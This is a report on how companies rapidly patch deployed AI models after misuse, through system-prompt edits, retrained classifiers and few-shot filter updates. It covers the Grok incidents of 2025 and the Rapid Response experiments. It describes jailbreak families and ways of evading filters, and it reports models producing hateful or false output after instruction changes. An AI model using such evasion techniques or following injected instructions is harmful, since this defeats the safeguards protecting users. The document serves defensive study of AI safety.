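# Rapid patching of deployed generative models after misuse is discovered

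## What a patch to a deployed model is and how to judge one

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or code in answer to a request. Once a company puts such a model into use, the public tries requests that no developer tested, and some users find a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets past the model's safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from giving harmful help, whether trained into the model or placed around it. Problems can also arise when users publish a stream of harmful answers, or when a court or regulator demands that some kind of output stop.

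A patch is a targeted change that a company makes to a model already in use, or to the software around it, to stop a known unwanted behaviour. The alternative is to wait for the next model. According to *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), vendors often release major versions only once or twice a year, and customers live with known safety gaps in between. The time between releases has since shortened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, appeared on July 9, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed eight weeks later, though that is still a long time to leave a working jailbreak in circulation.

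### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a doctor's note for an appointment that never took place, and says it is a prop for a play. The company's software puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Editing these instructions is the lightest kind of patch because it only changes text. OpenAI uses the system prompt for GPT-5.6's policy on when the model must ask for confirmation before a risky action on a user's computer. It says it does this partly so that it can update the policy rapidly if problems appear. But an instruction works only as far as the model follows it.

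The request is also checked by an input filter, a smaller AI system called a classifier that labels it as allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company's staff write a "constitution" of rules about what is and is not allowed, generate artificial examples from the rules, and train the classifier on them. To patch the filter, the company can rewrite a rule, add examples of a new attack and retrain, or simply move the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a request.

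If the request passes, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce an answer piece by piece. The model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how it does this. A company can change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen dataset. It can also leave the weights unchanged and either add a learned prefix, a short run of trained numbers placed before every input, or alter the activations while the model runs.

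An output filter then reads the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off. For a time Anthropic ran its input and output filters separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit this by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own, even though the two together were recognizably harmful. To address this, the paper introduces an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It also adds probes, very small classifiers that read the model's activations. Probes count as filters because they don't change the model. In Anthropic's current design, a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This reduces the extra computation to about 1%, from 23.7% for the first generation.

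When a filter fires, the user may see a refusal, or the company may send the request to a less capable model as a fallback.

Account controls work across conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. A company can also restrict a capability to verified professionals, withdraw a feature, or, in the extreme case, withdraw the whole model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026. Developers typically combine several of these measures rather than rely on any one, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice.

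### A changed filter or a changed model

When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the model itself is often unchanged. The June 2026 fix to Fable 5, for example, was a retrained classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also mentions that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. A new classifier on Fable 5 therefore blocks one way of reaching the shared model's abilities without removing any of them.

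This report uses "patch" for both kinds of change and identifies the layer that changed in each case. The distinction matters when reading test results because OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations on the model without the filters used in deployment, so a better filter would not change the scores. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. OpenAI credits new training techniques for that improvement.

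A filter can be as real a fix as a change to the weights. Frontier Mitigations reports that training a model to refuse changes its surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the training if someone is able to fine-tune the model again. Rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps can also defeat trained refusals. A company can at least replace a filter without disturbing everything else the model does.

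### How far the comparison with software holds

The word "patch" comes from software, where it means a small update that repairs a fault between major versions. Arif and colleagues explicitly compare their method to a software patch. Their learned prefix adds 0.003% to the parameters of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and a vendor could ship it to customers much as software firms ship updates. The comparison describes distribution reasonably well, but it is less apt for what the update repairs.

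Programmers can trace a software bug to particular lines of code, change them and understand why the failure has gone. In SQL injection, for example, an old attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that no input can pass for a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The post is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a CV or an email. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.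 Jailbreaks are slightly different, since the user attacks the model directly, but developers face the same obstacle to repairing the underlying cause, which is that they have no particular line of code to change.

A generative model is made up of a great many weights, set by training on a great deal of data. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that because data rather than a programmer's logic shapes these systems, their weaknesses are harder to pin down than those of ordinary software, though they can still be easy to exploit. As the essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* explains, developers who retrain a misbehaving model know only that the behaviour has stopped for the prompts they tested, and someone may still find another prompt that triggers it.

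The essay slightly overstates the contrast. Old bugs do return in ordinary software, so programmers keep regression tests, which check that something that worked before a change still works after it. AI developers have adopted the practice, and OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against new models. But a passed regression test is weaker evidence for a model. A programmer who has fixed a faulty line can argue from the code that related inputs are safe too, while a developer who has retrained a model can only test a sample of the endless possible paraphrases.

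### Speed, reliability and auditability

Three measures make it possible to compare patches as different as an edited instruction and a retrained model.

Speed is the time from a confirmed report to effect on every product surface. OpenAI describes its routine as reproducing a reported jailbreak, mitigating it and retesting. If a company takes a week to reproduce a jailbreak, this measure leaves that week out, so the date of the first report is also useful. The end date needs care too, because changes can reach some surfaces before others. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own apps, a developer platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and when it brought the model back in July 2026, its own products came first. Ordinary software offers a rough comparison. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures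 in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A security firm quoted there watched one attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw was disclosed. A company that hosts its own model ought to beat 43 days easily, since it does not have to wait for thousands of customers to install anything.

A patch's reliability is the share of targeted requests it blocks, including unseen variants, weighed against its false positives, the harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Researchers often report how well a patch blocks targeted requests as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut that rate from 86% to 4.4%. Unseen variants are the harder test, because a patch trained on ten examples of an attack should do well on those ten. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it therefore took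 half of the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreaks from an automated attacker whose prompts it had kept out of training.

Auditability is how far an outsider can establish what the company changed, when, why and with what effect. Software has public systems for this, including the CVE list, which gives each known flaw a number. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, argues that CVE entries should generally go to applications and frameworks and not to AI models, whose behaviours it regards as statistical properties. If that view prevails, a company that repairs a jailbreak will leave no numbered public record unless it chooses to. OpenAI does attach a dated change log to the GPT-6 Astra card, which is more than many companies offer. But the log's six entries for September 2026 cover clarified wording, corrected scores and new appendices in the document, not changes to a filter or to the model. The GPT-5.6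 card also notes that scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the published ones, so a model can evidently change while its name stays the same.

### One reported prompt, two blocks

In the forged doctor's note example, a user reports the exact prompt that worked, and an engineer adds a rule that blocks any request identical to it. The patch takes minutes and its log entry is very clear, but it stops almost no misuse, because changing a comma or swapping "play" for "film" produces a different string. David C warns against this kind of deny-list for the same reason.

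So the engineer widens the rule to block every request that contains the words "doctor's note". Now the reworded versions fail too, at least those that keep the phrase. But so does a parent asking whether a school can insist on a doctor's note, and a manager drafting a sick-leave policy. With invented figures, a test on 100 rewordings of the attack and 100 harmless questions about doctor's notes might come out like this:

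| Patch | Attacks blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Any mention of "doctor's note" | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

A trained classifier does better than either rule because it responds to more than the wording, but it involves the same tradeoff. It scores each request, and someone has to set the threshold at which requests are blocked. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent people. Improving both at once requires a classifier that better separates attacks from innocent requests.

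For this reason, a block rate is of little use on its own, and a fair comparison holds one side of the trade-off constant. Cunningham and colleagues held refusals constant by setting the thresholds of the older pair of filters and the new exchange classifier so that each design refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then paid people to attack both. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which is about half the rate. The counts are small enough that the difference could be partly luck, since at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities.

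False-positive rates can also mislead, because they depend on whose requests are counted. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers refused 0.38% of harmless queries, and the next refused 0.05%. These errors are concentrated in requests close to the forbidden subject, so a filter that rarely affects the average user may make a model useless to a toxicologist. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that developers who keep patching new vulnerabilities may end up with a model that declines legitimate medical questions.

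When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately used a broad filter that caught almost all questions about biology. It later explained that a finer filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the filter's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. By August 7, the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic wrote that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on research content that is harmful or dual-use (applicable to both medicine and weapons), but gave no figure for the harmful requests that the narrower filter might now let through.

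## Changing the system prompt: Grok in May and July 2025

Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to patch a model, because the company does not have to collect examples or train anything. In the doctor's note example, it could add an instruction not to write medical certificates, even as stage props. The instruction takes effect as soon as the servers load it. The edit is also one of the easiest patches to undo, because the company can restore the old text if the new text does damage.

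A bad edit to a system prompt takes effect as quickly as a fix. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its website and on the social network X. Twice in 2025, it began posting offensive material after its instructions changed.

### The unauthorised edit in May

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with replies about "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* (2025) reports that Grok spread this false information for several hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt, which it dated to the early hours of May 14, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic"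 and broke internal policies.

xAI did not publish the offending instruction or name the person who wrote it. Grok itself, when users asked, answered that its prompt told it to accept the genocide narrative as real and to reflect this even in unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cautions that Grok is not a reliable witness because language models often make things up. The supposed instruction does fit what users saw, but so would a plausible guess.

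Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that whoever made this change got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. This time it promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history of changes.

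### Sixteen hours in July

The next failure came less than eight weeks later. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that assembles what Grok reads before it replies on X. The update restored instructions that the company had retired, according to the xAI account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM on July 8, when xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X.

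On July 8, Grok's account announced that xAI was removing posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. This sounds like an output filter, but the announcement gave no details. The Decoder reported that xAI also reversed changes to Grok's prompt. On July 12, the company apologised and said it had deleted the retired code and reorganised the surrounding system. An AFP report carried by ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), adds that the update was meant to make Grok behave more like a human.

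Sixteen hours is a long time for a fault that xAI traced to a few lines of text, especially since the company had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. Editing a prompt is quick, but someone must first notice the problem and find the text to remove. The stricter review may not have helped either, because xAI had promised it for prompt edits, and the July instructions came through an update to other code.

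Outsiders had trouble identifying the text too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) at first suspected two lines in xAI's published prompt, which told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then blamed a different set of instructions, including a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and did not appear in the published prompts.

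### How much one sentence can do

A language model processes the system prompt, the user's message and any search results as one stream of text, so all of them can influence its response. Training makes the model give the system prompt extra weight, but other text can still outweigh it. In the doctor's note example, a user might paste in several pages of a convincing script before asking for the prop, and the model might then write it despite the instruction.

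xAI met a version of this problem within a week of the July failure. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web, where it could find the viral "MechaHitler" jokes. When they asked what it thought about something, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. Willison describes how xAI patched both faults on July 15 by adding lines to the prompt. One told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because some users were still getting Grok to search. Removing the bad instructions had not removed the material they had helped put on the web.

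An instruction can also affect far more than its author intended. The May episode is weak evidence of this if Grok was correct that somebody had told it to raise the subject everywhere. July is a better example, because the line that Willison quotes concerns Grok's tone and mentions neither Jews nor Hitler.

But the programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison cites, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update, since small prompt changes do not push other models into Nazism. If he is right, the tendency was already in Grok's weights and the retired instructions only brought it out, so deleting those instructions would stop the posts but leave the tendency in place. xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying model. Neither side published a test that could have settled the matter, such as running the same instructions on several models.

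A model that follows its system prompt more closely is easier to patch by editing that prompt, but also easier to misdirect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model behind Fable, complied more often than other recent Claude models with system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. An edit like the one in May would be more dangerous with such a model.

### Prompt edits as stopgaps and permanent rules

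Companies often edit the system prompt as a temporary fix until they can correct a problem in training. OpenAI tried this in April 2025 before withdrawing an update to GPT-4o. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the prompt for its Claude apps, and planned to address them in training for later models. But those updates do not reach the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products, so developers who use it get the original behaviour unless they write a similar instruction.

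Other edits are rules in their own right, such as the long new ban on reproducing song lyrics in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Willison reported in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Anthropic added the ban within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. He doubts that this was a coincidence. The ban covers possible workarounds, including lines pasted in one at a time and melodies written out note by note, and requires the model to keep refusing reworded requests for the rest of the conversation.

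The same edit forbids drawing known characters. It gives the example of a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a very fast blue hedgehog, and has the model decline to draw Sonic and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Fable 5.1 refused in almost the same words and drew the axolotl. His test shows how closely a model can copy a single example in its prompt, though one trial is weak evidence about other requests.

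These additions accumulate. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares a system prompt to a collection of warning signs, each hinting at something that once went wrong. In April 2026, OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex banned mentions of goblins, trolls and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* notes that Claude's prompt contains many hotfixes and asks whether Anthropic adds them one at a time or tests them in batches. This matters because two instructions that work separately may interfere with each other. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* (2026), Anthropic found that its newest models worked better with fewer instructions and that examples tended to constrain them.

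### What Grok's public history can verify

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* (2025) called xAI's decision to publish its prompts "genuinely interesting", and the public repository made some changes easy to audit. Anyone could read the exact sentences xAI added in the July 15 patch to Grok 4 and see that the company later extended one of them. Reporters could also use the repository to confirm that instructions had not changed. During the dispute over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (2026) used it to establish that the published safety instructions were two months old.

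For the July failure, however, the GitHub history was misleading because it never included the "not afraid to offend" line, as Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025). xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the repository contained what someone had chosen to upload, which was not necessarily what the servers were using. Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would still leave out instructions that other code inserts, unless xAI published those too. It also would not show the step that blocked hate speech before posting, or any change to the weights.

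Users can sometimes check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to print its instructions. Willison did this with ChatGPT's study mode, and several approaches produced the same text, which is fairly good evidence that it was real. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had written that the company deliberately left Grok's prompts unprotected so that people could read them. But in July 2025 a user reported that the expensive Grok 4 Heavy refused to print its prompt. Willison later thought the apparent refusal might be a display fault, and concluded that nobody outside the company could tell. 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* (2025) that Grok's website was accidentally exposing the instructions for characters including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist.

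The repository has also gone months without an update. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, dates the last update to December 2025, based on evidence up to June 3, 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, likewise showed no change for about six months. xAI had invited the public to comment on every change, but in late 2025 its GitHub page listed 46 open issues and 25 proposed edits awaiting a decision. When xAI released the code of its programming tool Grok Build in July 2026, it included the prompts, but Willison (2026) found that the release was a single upload with no earlier history.

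### Anthropic's published prompts

Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, records that Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, nine months before xAI, and promised to post future changes. Anthropic has kept publishing them, and the Future of Life Institute lists 25 dated versions across 13 models. The institute found no published prompts for the deployed models of the other seven companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to a regulator, so it does not help outside researchers.

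Anthropic's record is incomplete too. For current models, its *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. Willison found that Fable 5.1 had rules for ending abusive conversations that were absent from the published text. According to the model's output, the software adds these rules in a separate block of instructions when certain features are on. The published prompt also names six reminders that Anthropic may insert when a classifier fires, but does not give their wording. Both kinds of addition can give the model instructions that are not in its main prompt, as the code behind Grok's July failure did.

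Still, the dates let readers notice small changes. *Anthropic's Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one model's page, has entries for October 30 and November 9, 2026. The October text lists additional safety measures for Fable 5.1 in biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (work on building language models). The November text, which describes the newer Fable 5.2, lists only biology and cybersecurity. The page gives no reason for the change, and readers cannot tell from the prompt alone whether Anthropic removed the safeguard or just stopped mentioning it.

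## Retraining an input filter from a few examples: the Rapid Response experiments

An input filter can work even when the model doesn't follow the instructions in its system prompt. But engineers need examples of a new jailbreak to train the filter to recognise it, and they may have only one when the first report arrives.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a single example of a jailbreak can help block others like it. At the time, attackers were publicly breaking even the best new defences within hours of release, and a decade of work on protecting image classifiers from deliberate manipulation had brought little progress. The researchers therefore suggested that companies expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and quickly block others of the same kind, instead of counting on a filter that resists every attack.

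### From one prompt to a thousand

First, a user, a paid tester or a monitoring system catches a jailbreak that worked. A language model then writes many variations on it, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. Engineers use these variations to adapt a defence, for example by retraining the filter.

The generating model was usually Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers gave it the captured prompt and a different harmful goal, and asked it to summarise the strategy before writing a new prompt in the same style. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread over many harmful goals.

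In the doctor's note example, the strategy is to claim that the forged document is a prop for a play. The generating model might write prompts that use the same excuse to request a forged prescription, bank statement or job reference. Because the documents vary while the excuse stays the same, a filter trained on these prompts should learn to recognise the excuse. It could also learn to block every prompt that mentions a play, so the training data has to include harmless requests, which the researchers took from WildChat.

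Some of the generated prompts were useless. One was supposed to request bomb-making instructions, but the model instead wrote a question about how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. If engineers label such a prompt as an attack, they train the filter to block a harmless question.

### The benchmark

To compare defences, the researchers built RapidResponseBench, a public set of attacks and tests. It covers OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open chatbots, one from Meta and one from Mistral. Each chatbot's input filter is Meta's Llama Guard 2.

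The benchmark uses six families of attack. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The others hide the request inside an ordinary-looking task, tell the model to change its own rules, fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, or encode the request.

The researchers tested each defence on two kinds of new attack. In-distribution attacks use a strategy the defence has already seen, but ask for something different. Out-of-distribution attacks also alter the strategy, for example by encoding the request differently. If the captured prompt asked for a doctor's note as a stage prop, an in-distribution attack might ask for a prescription as a stage prop, and an out-of-distribution attack might say that the prescription was for a museum display. The training set and the two test sets each drew on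 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between them.

Another language model classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The researchers measured the effect on ordinary users by counting how many harmless WildChat questions the system refused.

### Five defences

The simplest defence used regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that match text. These are more flexible than the rule that blocked every mention of "doctor's note". A language model wrote a pattern for each known attack and had up to five tries to make it match the attack without matching harmless requests. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of in-distribution attacks more than 15-fold. They were considerably less effective against altered attacks, presumably because those no longer contained the same text.

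Another defence converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. It made attacks succeed less often, but it also lost much of its effect when the attacks changed.

The "guard few-shot" defence found the five known attacks most similar to each incoming request and gave them to the filter as examples, without changing the filter's weights. It worked better on altered attacks than the regexes or the embeddings did.

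The "defence prompt" was applied to the chatbot instead of the filter. A language model wrote short reminders about ethical principles, and software added the most suitable one to the end of each user's message. This defence sometimes worked better against altered attacks than against familiar ones.

"Guard fine-tuning" worked best. In this method, the researchers retrained the filter on about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, nearly all of them generated, and an equal number of harmless requests. With one observed example per attack strategy, it cut average attack success by 99.6% in distribution and 93.6% out of distribution.

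All five defences made the systems refuse more harmless questions, though fine-tuning added very few refusals. After retraining, the researchers reset the filter's threshold to match the old refusal rate on the training data, so the improvement did not come from a stricter cut-off. But both the filter's training and the refusal test used questions from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of why fine-tuning added so few refusals.

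### What a 240-fold reduction means

A cut of 99.6% leaves 0.4% of the original successes, or one in 250. The paper gives the reduction as more than 240-fold, which agrees after rounding. A cut of 93.6% leaves about one in 16, which the paper gives as more than 15-fold. These factors say nothing about how many attacks still succeed until they are applied to a starting rate. Suppose that 48% of attempts succeed before the patch:

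| Situation | Calculation | Success rate | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | | 48% | 480 |
| Same strategy, new request | 48% ÷ 240 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Altered strategy | 48% ÷ 15 | 3.2% | 32 |

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than these rates suggest. If each attempt has an independent 3.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.968²⁰, or about 48%, roughly the same as for one attempt before the patch. With the unaltered strategy, the attacker would need about 330 attempts for the same chance. The extra attempts may deter a casual user and give the company more chances to notice the account, but a script can send 20 prompts in a minute.

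The published factors are also averages over all the chatbots and attack families, but an attacker will choose whichever strategy the filter handles worst.

### More variety in the training data

The defences generally improved when the researchers supplied more observed examples of each strategy, up to 25 in some tests. With only one real example per strategy and no generated variations, the fine-tuned filter let through an average of 12% of attacks across both test sets. With 1,000 attempts at generating variations per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

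The comparison is fair because the researchers kept the amount of training data the same, repeating the one real example to fill the dataset when they had no variations. The ninefold improvement therefore came from variety. Variations helped regexes and embeddings less, roughly halving attack success. The defence prompt beat both regexes and fine-tuning without variations, but it hardly improved with them and ended up behind both.

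The quality of the generating model mattered less. Among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, replacing the weakest with the strongest reduced attack success against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady from model to model, and the other defences changed little. One possible reason for the uneven results is that models with stronger safety training are more likely to refuse to write jailbreaks. A company in a hurry would probably gain more from generating additional variations than from waiting for its best model.

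### What the benchmark leaves out

The researchers chose the altered attacks without looking for weaknesses in the patched filter. A real attacker can keep changing a blocked prompt until it gets through. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it, but they did not test this. The 15-fold reduction is therefore better evidence of protection against people who vary a known jailbreak than against people who study the patch.

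The benchmark also gives the defender a successful jailbreak to start with. In practice someone has to find it, and a person using a jailbreak for serious harm has good reason not to report it. The experiments assume that a company can recognise harmful answers after sending them, even if it cannot check them in time to stop them. That assumption is reasonable when a chatbot openly explains a crime, but less so when the harmful request looks like routine chemistry.

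Even a quick patch comes after at least one harmful answer. The researchers think rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the company can intervene before the user has everything they need. It is much less suitable when a single answer can cause great damage.

RapidResponseBench counts examples rather than hours, so its results provide little information about speed. It also adapts each defence to all the strategies at once, whereas a company would add patches one after another over months, and later patches might weaken earlier ones.

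### Anthropic's use of the method

Anthropic adopted rapid response six months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the experiments as an important reason to believe rapid repairs are feasible. The company planned to generate variations on newly discovered jailbreaks and reinforce its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the danger. It searched for jailbreaks by offering rewards to outside testers, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and running slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations.

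Anthropic also repeated the experiment on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company divided the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%, about a 20-fold reduction. This is much closer to the benchmark's result for altered attacks than to its result for familiar ones. It is more convincing than either because real people invented the later attacks, but they did so before the retrained classifier existed, so they could not adapt to it.

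Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one or two hours. Deploying it could take days, and Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days overall. Training is therefore a small part of the delay, and a company that wants faster patches should look first at how it finds jailbreaks and releases changes.

The same report predicts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. Whether that is realistic depends on how often new ones appear and how long each takes to patch. If every patch takes one day, a new jailbreak can appear no more than once every 5 to 10 days, and if every patch takes ten days, no more than once every 50 to 100 days. A stronger filter helps by making new jailbreaks rarer. Cunningham and colleagues report that in over 1,700 hours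 of testing against Anthropic's later classifiers, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

In Anthropic's experiment, retraining also raised false positives on GPQA-bio, a set of difficult biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%, or another 36 blocked questions per thousand. This increase could easily go unnoticed in a test that used only WildChat. Anthropic thought adding more harmless advanced biology questions to the training data would probably help. It continued to use retrained classifiers as patches, including for Fable 5 in June 2026.

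### Adding examples without retraining

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, proposed a patch that requires no training. Their system keeps a library of harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply. When a user sends a message, the system finds the most similar requests in the library, usually four, and places them and their replies in front of the message to show the chatbot how to refuse that kind of request. The method resembles guard few-shot, except that the chatbot, rather than the filter, reads the examples.

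Engineers patch a new jailbreak by adding examples of it to the library. For two of the three attacks tested, 8 to 16 new entries were enough for the software to find the right kind of example almost every time, even among 50,000 others. An engineer could reverse such a patch by deleting the entries, and a dated list of additions would make a clear log.

Protection varied by attack and by chatbot. The researchers added 100 examples of each of three attacks, two of them from RapidResponseBench, and tested three small open chatbots. Average attack success fell from 58.3% to 9.7% for requests hidden inside another task, from 53.4% to 20.4% for prompts that tell the model to change its rules, and from 13.3% to zero for a translation attack. On Alibaba's Qwen, the rule-changing attack still worked 32.6% of the time, down from 42.9%. The test requests were new but used known strategies, so they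 correspond to the easier half of the benchmark.

The best method in the Rapid Response experiments fine-tuned the filter and left the chatbot unchanged, so one retrained filter could protect several chatbots. Chen and colleagues partly misunderstand this when they argue that their approach uses less computing than Rapid Response because repeatedly fine-tuning language models takes a lot of it and can make them forget what they have learned. They do not directly compare their system with that method. With four examples per message, a test workload on their system took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9 and needed almost twice as much memory.

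### Filters that keep learning

A filter can become less reliable even if nobody attacks it deliberately, because the jailbreaks in circulation change. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

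They then retrained a detector every week on recent requests, using its own predictions as labels. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it still blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector could recognise most of the next week's attacks. The method fails when an attack is completely new. If the detector labels it as harmless, the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

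To catch new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that checks whether the suspicious part of a prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests. The monitor found some attacks that the detector missed, but it also raised more false alarms, so they recommend using it to alert human analysts. It can help find jailbreaks that nobody reports. Piet and colleagues still assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it.

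Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *AdaptiveGuard*, working with an Australian toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. Their filter measures how much each request differs from its training data and updates itself on the unfamiliar ones. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for a version of Llama Guard. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives, remained at about 85 out of 100 on older data. However, a harmful request that looks ordinary would not trigger an update.

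*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that weakness in a comparison. The AdaptiveGuard filter did fairly well on new jailbreaks but never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because their wording didn't seem unusual. Ming, Chen and colleagues' own system has been the main way of updating a commercial filter from Sangfor, a Shenzhen company, since April 2026. It is the closest of these projects to a full patching process.

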